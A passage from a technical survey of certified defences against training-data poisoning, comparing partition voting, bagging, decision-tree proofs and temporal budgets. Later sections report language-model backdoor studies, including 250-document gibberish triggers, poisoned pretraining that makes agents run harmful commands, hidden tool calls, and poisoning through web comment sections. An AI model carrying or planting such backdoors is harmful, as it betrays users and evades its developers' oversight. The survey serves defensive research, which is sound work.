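Rose and Oprea's budget does not have to be reversed, because it counts altered examples and measures each change with a symmetric distance. The budget also covers changes to the test input. A provider who holds poisoned reports and a message with a trigger can therefore certify that a model trained on the clean reports would have given the same label to the message without the trigger.

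### Decision trees and removals from the data in hand

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, start from the received data by design. They assume that an attacker contributed up to $n$ of the examples in a training set $T$, and consider every dataset from which the attacker could have started:

$$\Delta_n(T) = \{\,T' \subseteq T : |T \setminus T'| \le n\,\}.$$

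A prediction is safe if training on each of these smaller datasets gives the same label.

A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. To build the tree, the learner repeatedly picks the question that best separates the classes. Drews and colleagues illustrate their method with 13 numbers, each labelled white or black. The best question is whether a number is at most 10. The four numbers above 10 are all black. Of the other nine, seven are white and two are black, so the tree labels the input 5 white.

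If an attacker contributed up to two of the 13 numbers, there are 92 possible clean datasets. The tool Antidote avoids building 92 trees by working with counts. The same question remains a best choice whichever two numbers are missing. On the side where the input 5 falls, white's share ranges from 5 out of 7, if both missing numbers are white, to 100%, if both are black. White is always in the majority, so the prediction is safe.

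For larger trees, Antidote follows only the path that the test input takes. At each step it stores the examples that reach that point and how many of them might be missing. When several questions could be the best one, it has to follow them all. One version merges the resulting possibilities after each step, which is fast but imprecise. A second, more precise version keeps them separate. On black-and-white images of 1s and 7s, with trees three questions deep and 64 suspect images, the merging version proved 15 of 100 test predictions safe and took 0.7 seconds on average. The second version proved 52 safe and took 32 seconds on average.

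Drews and colleagues used decision trees two questions deep on greyscale images and proved 38 of 100 predictions safe against 64 suspect images among 13,007. Each proof took about 800 seconds on average and covered more than $10^{174}$ datasets. For one image of a 7, the proof held for 192 suspect images. With trees three questions deep, the more precise version of their method exceeded the one-hour limit on every greyscale image, even when only 0.05% of the training images were suspect.

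The figure of 38 in 100 counts stable predictions whether or not they are correct, so it is not a certified accuracy, although these trees classify 97.6% of the test images correctly. It also gives no guarantee against the insertion of 64 new images into the 13,007. A defender can use the certificate to check whether past contributions could have changed a prediction, but not whether future contributions could.

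### What one unit of the budget covers

The largest radius in a list of results may be measured in the smallest unit, so the table below restates some published figures in common units, using the conversion rules for symmetric difference and edit distance.

| Published result | Insertions or removals | Replacements of any kind | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, MNIST: median of 509 insertions plus removals | 509 | 254 | 509 |
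| DPA, CIFAR-10: median of 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| DPA, German traffic signs: median of 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Semi-supervised DPA, MNIST: median of 645 label changes | 0 | 0 | 645 |
| Semi-supervised DPA, CIFAR-10: median of 392 label changes | 0 | 0 | 392 |
| Bagging, MNIST: 91.1% certified at an edit distance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DPA's figures for label changes equal its figures for insertions because the hash in these experiments ignores labels. On MNIST, the semi-supervised version therefore raises the median number of certified label changes from 509, not 254, to 645, but it gives up all protection against insertions.

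In a footnote, Levine and Feizi compare medians measured in different units and say that bagging's certificates are smaller than DPA's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The comparison supports that claim for insertions. For modifications, bagging would need a median of only 255 on MNIST, or 5 on CIFAR-10, to exceed DPA's.

MNIST also provides a case in which the conversion reverses the ranking. At a budget of 100, DPA with 1,200 partitions certifies 92.11% of the test images and bagging certifies 91.1%. But DPA's budget is a symmetric difference, while bagging's is a number of modifications, and 100 modifications are a symmetric difference of 200. At 200, DPA certifies only 86.45%, more than four percentage points below bagging. Finite Aggregation, by Wang and colleagues, certifies 88.49% at 200, which is also below bagging.

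Even the comparison for insertions can be unfair to bagging. A prediction that withstands 100 modifications has a vote gap of at least 30.7 percentage points. By Jia and colleagues' formula for attackers who only insert, a gap that size is enough to withstand 160 insertions. Bagging's 91.1% therefore also applies at 160 insertions, where DPA's figure is between 86.45% and 92.11%.

The same questions arise for Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10. The two figures they give for DPA, over 46% at 10 poisoned examples and about 34% at 20, come from different ensembles, as their own results show:

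| Attack on CIFAR-10 | DPA, 50 partitions | DPA, 250 partitions | Bagging methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 insertions | 46.44% | 44.31% | under 40% |
| 20 insertions | 19.36% | 34.01% | under 25% |
| 10 modifications | 19.36% | 34.01% | under 40% |
| 20 modifications | 0% | 18.99% | under 25% |

No single DPA ensemble reaches both 46% and 34%. The ensemble with 250 partitions is ahead of bagging at both insertion budgets, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion holds for insertions if bagging's figures come from its insertion certificate. If those figures come from the certificate for all three operations, they understate what bagging can guarantee against insertions alone. For modifications, the ranking is uncertain because the table has only upper limits for bagging.

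The base classifiers also differ. Levine and Feizi, like Wang and colleagues, use the Network-in-Network architecture, while Jia and colleagues use ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Any difference in certified accuracy may come partly from how well each network learns from a few hundred images.

Chen and colleagues state budgets as a percentage of the number of groups they divide the data into. With 50 groups, a budget of 25% is 12 insertions or removals, or about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Reading the 25% as a share of the dataset would overstate the budget by a factor of about 1,000.

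Second-hand descriptions can also be unreliable. Rose and Oprea's survey of earlier work lists the nearest-neighbour certificates as a defence against label flipping, although they cover insertions, removals and modifications. A reader should look for the formula that defines the set of permitted poisoned datasets.

Certificates can also guarantee different properties. Ghitu and Wicker report more than 90% certified validity for generated text of 20 or more tokens at a budget of nine poisoned examples. DPA's median budget on CIFAR-10 is also nine, but DPA guarantees an unchanged label, whereas validity only excludes a specified set of harmful outputs. Ghitu and Wicker also certify the validity of an AI agent's tool calls, such as a request to transfer money, with 0.5% of the training data poisoned.

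### One attack per input or one for the whole test set

A pointwise certificate allows a separate attack on each test input, whereas a collective certificate covers a single attack on the whole test set.

Suppose five filters, each trained on a separate group of reports, classify three messages. Each message is labelled "spam" by three votes to two.

| Filter | Message A | Message B | Message C |
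|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | not spam | spam |
| 2 | spam | not spam | not spam |
| 3 | spam | spam | not spam |
| 4 | not spam | spam | spam |
| 5 | not spam | spam | spam |

One forged report can change one filter, which is enough to change the label of any one of the three messages, so the pointwise certificates guarantee none of the labels at a budget of one. But no filter votes "spam" on all three messages, so one report can change at most two labels. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one of the three labels will stay the same, but doesn't identify which one.

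Chen and colleagues calculate this number with an integer program. Let $A_g$ be 1 if the attack reaches group $g$ and 0 otherwise, and let $f_g(x)$ be the vote of the model trained on that group. If an input $x$ has $V_x(\hat y)$ votes for its predicted class $\hat y$ and $V_x(y)$ for a rival class $y$, the attack can at worst change these counts to

$$\overline{V}_x(\hat y) = V_x(\hat y) - \sum_g A_g\,\mathbb{1}[f_g(x) = \hat y], \qquad \overline{V}_x(y) = V_x(y) + \sum_g A_g\,\mathbb{1}[f_g(x) \ne y].$$

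A solver looks for the values of $A_g$ that let a rival win on as many test inputs as possible. In the basic case, where each example belongs to one group, the limit on the attack is

$$\sum_g A_g \le r_{\text{ins}} + r_{\text{del}} + 2r_{\text{mod}}.$$

Subtracting the solver's maximum from the number of test inputs gives the number of predictions that are guaranteed not to change. To calculate certified accuracy, the defender includes only correctly classified inputs in the program.

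In ordinary bagging, the program needs a yes-or-no variable for each training example, because two examples may be in different bags. When a hash assigns the examples to groups, the program needs only one variable per group. For CIFAR-10 with 50 groups, this reduces the number of variables from 50,000 to 50. The problem is still hard in general, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of test inputs.

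Chen and colleagues therefore also split the test set into small batches, solve each batch separately and add up the worst cases. The sum is valid but may overstate the damage, because it allows the attacker a different dataset for each batch. With one input per batch, this gives the pointwise certificate. On CIFAR-10, batching always gave better certificates than the full problem, for which the solver could return only a loose bound within its time limit.

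### Hash bagging beyond separate groups

When each example belongs to one group, hash bagging divides the data as DPA does. Chen and colleagues extend it to any number and size of groups by using several hash functions. Each function divides the whole training set into separate groups, so an inserted example enters at most one group per function.

If each group holds 5% of the data, one hash function produces 20 groups and two produce 40. One insertion can then change one vote in 20 or two votes in 40, which is 5% in both cases. This explains why Chen and colleagues found similar results for 20 and 40 groups when the budget was the same percentage of the groups. The bound of $r_{\text{ins}} + r_{\text{del}} + 2r_{\text{mod}}$ applies to each hash function separately, so applying it to all 40 groups together would underestimate the attack by half.

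The choice of groups made a larger difference than the collective calculation. On Bank, a two-class dataset of 35,211 training records, Chen and colleagues trained 20 models on 5% of the data each, using either ordinary bagging, which picks records at random, or hash bagging. They counted the attack budget in modifications for ordinary bagging and in insertions or removals for hash bagging. At a budget of one, pointwise certified accuracy was 32.30% with ordinary bagging and 77.88% with hash bagging. At a budget of two, it was 0% with ordinary bagging and 74.03% with hash bagging.

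The collective calculation then added a few points at most:

| Dataset and number of groups | Insertions or removals | Pointwise | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 20 | 1 | 77.88% | 78.31% |
| Bank, 20 | 5 | 38.17% | 38.81% |
| Electricity, 20 | 5 | 73.62% | 74.58% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 12 | 79.43% | 81.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 25 | 23.15% | 26.35% |

Chen and colleagues also report the gains as a reduction in the number of predictions that an attack could change, which makes them look larger. On Electricity, another two-class dataset, one insertion could change up to 142 of 10,000 predictions according to the pointwise certificates and up to 85 according to the collective one. This is a 40% reduction, but certified accuracy rises only from 76.81% to 77.01%.

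The same name can also refer to different measures in different papers. Wang and colleagues call the pointwise figure the "certified fraction" and reserve "certified accuracy" for the collective one, but Levine and Feizi use "certified accuracy" for the pointwise figure.

Wang and colleagues calculated pointwise and collective figures on CIFAR-10 at a budget of one insertion or removal, with $k = 50$. DPA's pointwise figure was 67.85% and its collective figure 68.79%. For Finite Aggregation with $d = 32$, the figures were 68.92% and 69.34%. Finite Aggregation's lead shrinks from 1.07 to 0.55 points when both methods are evaluated against a single attack on the whole test set. About half of its pointwise lead at this budget therefore came from a better estimate of what one attack can do rather than from greater resistance to it.

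Readers should therefore compare a collective figure only with another collective figure. The figure also holds only for one fixed test set, so a provider can't apply it to next week's messages. Someone who wants assurance about a single loan decision needs the pointwise certificate.

### Certainty or a failure probability

DPA, Finite Aggregation and hash bagging count the votes of the models they use, so their certificates hold with certainty if the implementation is correct. Bagging with random samples has to estimate the vote of all possible bags, so it can overstate a radius by chance.

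Wang and colleagues describe bagging's results as having an "error rate of 0.1%". Jia and colleagues divide this 0.1% among all 10,000 test images, which allows each image an error probability of only one in ten million, so the figure does not mean that one certificate in 1,000 is wrong.

Wang and colleagues object that the total error grows without limit in a deployed system, where new inputs keep arriving. If a mail provider kept the allowance of one in ten million and certified a million messages a day, the bound on the chance of at least one invalid radius would be 10% after one day and 100% after ten, at which point it would guarantee nothing.

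The provider can avoid this by planning for more messages from the start. Suppose it allows for ten billion, enough for 27 years. For a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, with 60,000 training examples, bags of 100 and ten classes, the certified edit radius falls from 393 to 377. The drop is small for a million times as many messages because the estimate depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm. The objection is correct for a fixed allowance per input, but a provider that can set an upper limit on the number of inputs can resolve it by accepting a slightly smaller radius.

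A harder problem is that the calculation assumes the test inputs don't depend on which bags the defender drew. An attacker who can query the models could search for inputs on which the 1,000 sampled models happen to agree more than the full set of possible models would.

In a paper, "exact" may mean only that there is no sampling error. Levine and Feizi use it this way for DPA, whose radius can still be far below the number of changes the model would withstand. "Tight" means nobody can prove a larger guarantee from the same information. For Jia and colleagues, that information is the bounds on the vote probabilities, and for Chen and colleagues it is the contents of the groups and the individual votes. Antidote's proofs are free of sampling error but not tight, so a prediction it fails to prove safe may still be safe.

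### The main defences side by side

Figures in the table below are directly comparable only if the dataset, the budget and the type of guarantee all match. Results are pointwise unless marked otherwise, and percentages are certified accuracies unless the entry names another measure. "Trigger covered" means the certificate also covers a change to the test input.

| Defence | Budget | Changes allowed | Trigger covered | Guarantee | Headline result |
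|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Levine and Feizi | Symmetric difference | Insertions and removals; a modification counts as two | No | Certain | Median of 509 on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10 |
| Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues | Symmetric difference | As for DPA | No | Certain | 50.31% on CIFAR-10 at 10 |
| Run-off election, Rezaei and colleagues | Symmetric difference | As for DPA | No | Certain | 37.15% on MNIST at 500 |
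| PECAN, Zhang and colleagues | Symmetric difference, plus a limit on the trigger | As for DPA, plus the test input | Yes | Certain | Success of the BadNets attack cut from 90.24% to 0.67% (measured, not certified) |
| Private training with privacy profiles, Saxena and colleagues | Insertions plus removals | As for DPA | No | Probabilistic | About 26 changes on CIFAR-10 for a vote of 90% to 10% (approximate formula) |
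| Hash bagging, Chen and colleagues | Separate limits | Insertions, removals and modifications | No | Certain, collective | 43.4% on CIFAR-10 at 12 insertions or removals |
| Bagging, Jia and colleagues | Edit distance | Insertions, removals and modifications | No | Probabilistic | 91.1% on MNIST at 100 |
| Nearest neighbours within a fixed distance | Edit distance | Insertions, removals and modifications | No | Certain, collective | About 41% on MNIST at 1,000 |
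| Bagging with noise, Rose and Oprea | Number of altered examples, with limits on each change | Modifications | Yes | Probabilistic | Over 45% on two-class MNIST with 2% of images altered |
| RAB, Weber and colleagues | $\ell_2$ norm over all training features | Changes to features | Optional | Probabilistic for neural networks, certain for nearest neighbours | Largest radius of 2 on two-class MNIST |
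| Semi-supervised DPA, Levine and Feizi | Number of changed labels | Label changes | No | Certain | Median of 645 on MNIST and 392 on CIFAR-10 |
| Random label flips, Rosenfeld | Number of changed labels | Label changes | No | Certain | At least half of CIFAR-10 images at 175 |
| Antidote, Drews and colleagues | Removals from the received data | Insertions | No | Certain | 38 of 100 predictions stable on two-class MNIST at 64 |
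| Outlier removal, Steinhardt and colleagues | Insertions as a share of the clean data | Insertions | No | Approximate, for average error | Error of at most 7% on two-class MNIST at 30% |

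## Deciding how large a budget is needed

A defender who reads a certificate correctly still has to decide whether 10, 100 or 1,000 changes are enough. The answer depends on who can reach the training data, what they can do to it and how much money or effort each change takes.

### When removals are a real threat

An attacker can remove training data by keeping it from arriving, without breaking into anyone's storage. Contributors can withhold their own examples, and a website's owner can block the crawlers that collect pages for training. An attacker could also send takedown requests, or report genuine users as abusive so that a mail provider discards what they submit. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) considers an attacker who blocks genuine uploads and submits the same content later.

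Filters may give attackers another way to remove training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied text that strangers can add to web pages through comment sections. The filters they tested accept or reject a whole page, on criteria such as repetition and the ratio of symbols to words. An attacker who fills the comments under a genuine article with junk might therefore get the article itself discarded. Graf and colleagues did not test this, but they found that poisoned comments lowered the share of pages passing the filters only from 7.2% to 5.5%, so poison that isn't designed to get pages discarded removes few of them.

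An insertion-only budget is enough when the defender already holds the genuine data and the attacker can only submit more. For partition voting and bagging, though, the radius under a symmetric-difference budget is the same whether or not removals are ruled out. A defender who uses either method can therefore allow for removals anyway and only has to estimate how large the budget should be. Whether the attacker can remove data matters more for defences that cover only insertions, such as the outlier removal of Steinhardt and colleagues.

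### A number of examples or a share of the dataset

A percentage is a sensible budget if the amount of poison grows with the dataset. If 1% of a provider's users are spammers, collecting twice as many reports brings in twice as many forgeries. A count is better if the attacker's resources are fixed. Someone who can write 250 web pages can do so whether a developer collects a million pages or a billion.

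*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned examples still works against language models when the training dataset is larger. Earlier work had assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be a very large amount of text.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which made 72 models in all. The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

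The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100, so the threshold was always between those two numbers. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest. The threshold therefore grew by a factor of at most 2.5 while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold. It did not grow in proportion to the dataset, though it may have grown slowly.

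Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even with the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

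The study's limits matter for choosing a budget. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the behaviours were simple. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining, the initial training on web text, survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### Later tests of the constant number

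*SilentCall* (2026) confirms the main finding for fine-tuning, but with a higher threshold. It reports 161 training runs meant to teach a model with 4 billion parameters to make hidden calls to outside tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, much less than in the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues.

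Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour and the later training stages. They poisoned the pretraining data of future software agents to make them run a harmful command, then trained the models further on clean data only. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and on 92.7% for one with 4 billion. All the models received 100 billion tokens, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data.

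Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison on the largest model, using a different trigger that was less effective to begin with. When they cut the poison from 0.1% to 0.0005%, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%, with a single run at each level. The lower level is still 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the target behaviour and on how later training affects it.

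Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for poison that makes a model favour one brand over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

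*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes a mechanism, based on the mathematics of a single artificial neuron, in which the trigger has to be stronger as the share of poison falls. When the share falls to a twentieth of its earlier value, the trigger has to be about 4.5 times as strong if the neuron cannot learn new features, but only about 2.1 times as strong if it can. In this model, adding clean data still weakens the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples, but only slowly.

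The 250-document attack is one example that works against an unprotected model. Other attacks may need fewer documents, so 250 is not a safe threshold. But the example does show that a defender can learn little from a budget of 0.001% or 0.01% without converting it into a number of documents.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

More clean data can help a defender who predicts by a vote among models trained on separate partitions, although it did little to protect the models that Souly and colleagues tested. Ten times as many reports allow ten times as many partitions of the same size, which raises the largest certifiable radius tenfold.

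Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that no defence can do fundamentally better. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts the right label for a given input with a fixed probability, such as 75%. The conjecture is that, in a training set of $N$ examples, an attacker can reduce any learner to random guessing on that input with an expected number of changes of at most

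$$c\,\frac{N}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and may insert and remove examples, so the attack size is a symmetric difference. The statement concerns one input at a time because some inputs take more data to learn than others. A handwritten 1, for instance, is usually easier than an 8.

Wang and colleagues analyse three kinds of task:

- **Matching labels to known groups.** The learner can already tell $k$ classes apart and only has to find out which label belongs to which. It needs on the order of $k$ examples, and about $N/k$ changes defeat it.
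- **Memorising unrelated inputs.** With $m$ possible inputs that reveal nothing about each other, the learner needs on the order of $m$ examples, and about $N/m$ changes defeat it.
- **Separating Gaussian clouds.** Each of $k$ classes is a cloud of points with the same spread. The learner needs at least on the order of $k/\Delta$ examples, and about $N\Delta/k$ changes defeat it. The number $\Delta$ is small when the input is almost equally close to two class centres.

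A more general argument supports the conjecture. Suppose the reports could come from either of two populations that differ in 1% of cases and call for different labels. A learner needs at least on the order of 100 reports to tell which population they came from. An attacker who replaces about 1% of the reports can make one population look exactly like the other.

This argument gives only a minimum for $n$, as does the result for Gaussian clouds. If a learner needs far more examples than the minimum, the two sides no longer match. Noisy labels are an example that is not in the paper. Suppose 51% of users label a certain message "spam" and 49% "not spam", and the provider wants to predict the majority label. A majority vote needs about 1,100 reports to be right 75% of the time, so for a million reports $N/n$ is about 900. But "spam" leads by about 20,000 of those million reports, and an attacker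 has to insert about that many to overturn the majority. The gap grows as the split approaches 50–50, so no constant $c$ can account for it. The conjecture therefore appears to need a restriction on label noise.

If the conjecture holds for a task, partition voting is optimal up to a constant factor. With about $n$ examples per partition, there are $N/n$ partitions, and a clear majority withstands a fixed fraction of $N/n$ changes. The remaining way to gain robustness is to find base classifiers that learn from less data.

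Wang and colleagues trained DPA's classifiers on randomly altered copies of their training images as well as the originals, a standard technique called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, so DPA could use twice as many partitions and withstood roughly twice as many changes. On the German traffic signs, it withstood more than three times as many.

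The same reasoning may explain why nearest-neighbour defences certify more than DPA on CIFAR-10 when the user accepts low accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave DPA a base classifier that uses the same image features and also relies on neighbouring examples. DPA then became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defences, which suggests that their advantage came from needing less data.

### When examples cost the attacker almost nothing

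All of these estimates assume that an attacker can afford only so many examples. Wang and Feizi object that this is often false, because someone who can post one poisoned page can post thousands, and one person can pose as many users. They propose limiting when the attack takes place instead. Each example carries a timestamp for when it became available, and there are two budgets:

- **Earliness** is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
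- **Duration** is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

Suppose a provider collects reports for 24 months and a spammer forges or suppresses reports in months 17 to 19. Counting inclusively, the attack has an earliness of eight months and a duration of three, however many reports it involves.

The baseline defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model each month on recent data and takes a vote of the latest models. Suppose 24 models vote and each was trained on a single month of data. An attack that began eight months ago can affect only the eight newest models, so a unanimous vote falls to 16 against 8 at worst. A unanimous vote is safe against any attack that began at most 11 months ago, or 12 if ties go to the original winner.

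Training each model on several months of data weakens the guarantee for duration. If each model is trained on the latest 12 months of data at the time, one poisoned month can affect 12 models, whereas affecting that many would take 12 poisoned months if each model were trained on a single month. The guarantee for earliness stays the same, because older models were not trained on the recent data.

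Wang and Feizi tested the method by sorting 191,939 HuffPost news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. A model trained only on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, and longer training periods were slightly worse on average because the news changes. With 24 single-month models, they certified what they call a "sizable share" of the test headlines, relative to that accuracy, against attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. A provider that already retrains its filter every month would need little extra training, since it can keep the old models.

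The certificate is valid only if attackers cannot set the timestamps. They can choose when to post, but they must not be able to backdate what they post. HuffPost assigns its own publication dates, whereas the author of an ordinary web page can print any date on it. A collector can instead record when it first saw each example. This works for a mail provider that receives reports every day, but a developer who downloads twenty years of web pages at once would give them all the same date.

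Time limits also don't help against a spammer who never stops. But if each model is trained on a single month of data, each example can affect only one vote, so the same ensemble certifies against a limited number of insertions and removals. Wang and Feizi suggest combining the two kinds of budget.

### Counting users or sources

The provider could also measure attack size in accounts. With a partition vote, it would assign each report to a partition by hashing the sender's account number instead of the report's content. All the reports from one account then go to the same partition, so DPA's proof carries over with accounts in place of examples. A vote of 70 filters to 30 is safe against 19 malicious accounts, even if each submits a million reports. An attacker who takes over an existing account and rewrites its reports also uses only one unit of the budget, because the reports stay in their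 partition.

This budget is useful only if an attacker cannot easily obtain many account numbers. A spammer with a few thousand accounts, like those in the Gmail attacks, would far exceed a budget of 19. The provider would have to tie each account to something that is expensive to obtain in bulk, such as a verified phone number. Very active users could also make some partitions much larger than others.

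For web text, the natural source to count is the website, but comment sections let attackers write on sites they don't own. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the crawled pages they examined. In simulations, 71.9% of comments placed on such pages survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. An attempt to poison a crawled page through a comment therefore has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 192,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents included. The chance may be lower in practice, because some pages with comments may not let strangers post.

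If those 250 documents come from 250 different websites, a budget counted in websites protects no better than one counted in documents. A developer would need to know who wrote each part of a page, which web crawls rarely record. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security.

### How far certificates for language models reach

Ghitu and Wicker published their certificates for generated text in February 2026. They use DPA's symmetric-difference budget and a vote over partitions, which they call shards. Their method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes must change to produce a particular harmful output.

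Suppose ten models vote on an AI agent's next action. Six vote to check an account balance, three to list payments and one to transfer money. Changing two votes could make "list payments" win by 5 to 4, so the choice is stable against only one changed vote. But "transfer money" would win only if at least three votes changed. Three would have to move to it from the leading option, making the count 3 for checking the balance, 3 for listing payments and 4 for the transfer. If only the transfer is harmful, the output therefore remains valid when any two votes change.

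In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a model with about 1 billion parameters to choose among 150 tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and trained a separate version of the model on each. The median radius was 249, close to the ceiling of 250 and equal to about 0.5% of the training data. For arbitrary replacements, the radius was 124, or about 0.25%. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model.

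The vote was also slow. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per response, versus 0.3 seconds for the original model. When Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest of the computation, responses were about six times faster, but the median radius fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

The figure of over 90% validity at a budget of nine comes from a different experiment, which trained models to prefer harmless answers. It used 20 shards and three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The figure is a collective certificate for batches of 100 prompts. When prompts were certified individually, only 26% to 55% of them, depending on the model, were certified against an attacker producing the first harmful token. Stability was even harder to certify. At this budget, the certified part of an answer averaged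 about one token, even with a run-off election.

The collective figure also needs some caution, because the optimisation problem used to compute it may contain a misprint. As printed, the problem lets the attacker exploit only models that already vote for the harmful token, whereas the proof excludes exactly those models. A program that followed the printed version would greatly underestimate the attack.

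In practice, the ensembles resisted more poisoning than their certificates cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a known attack, the attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of cases against a single model and in at most 5.7% against an ensemble of 20.

All of these certificates concern fine-tuning data and assume that the original model is trustworthy, so they do not cover poison in the pretraining data, where Souly and colleagues placed their 250 documents. Certifying a pretrained model against 250 insertions by partition voting would take at least 500 partitions, even if every vote were unanimous. Splitting the 260 billion training tokens of their largest model 500 ways would leave 520 million in each partition. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters.
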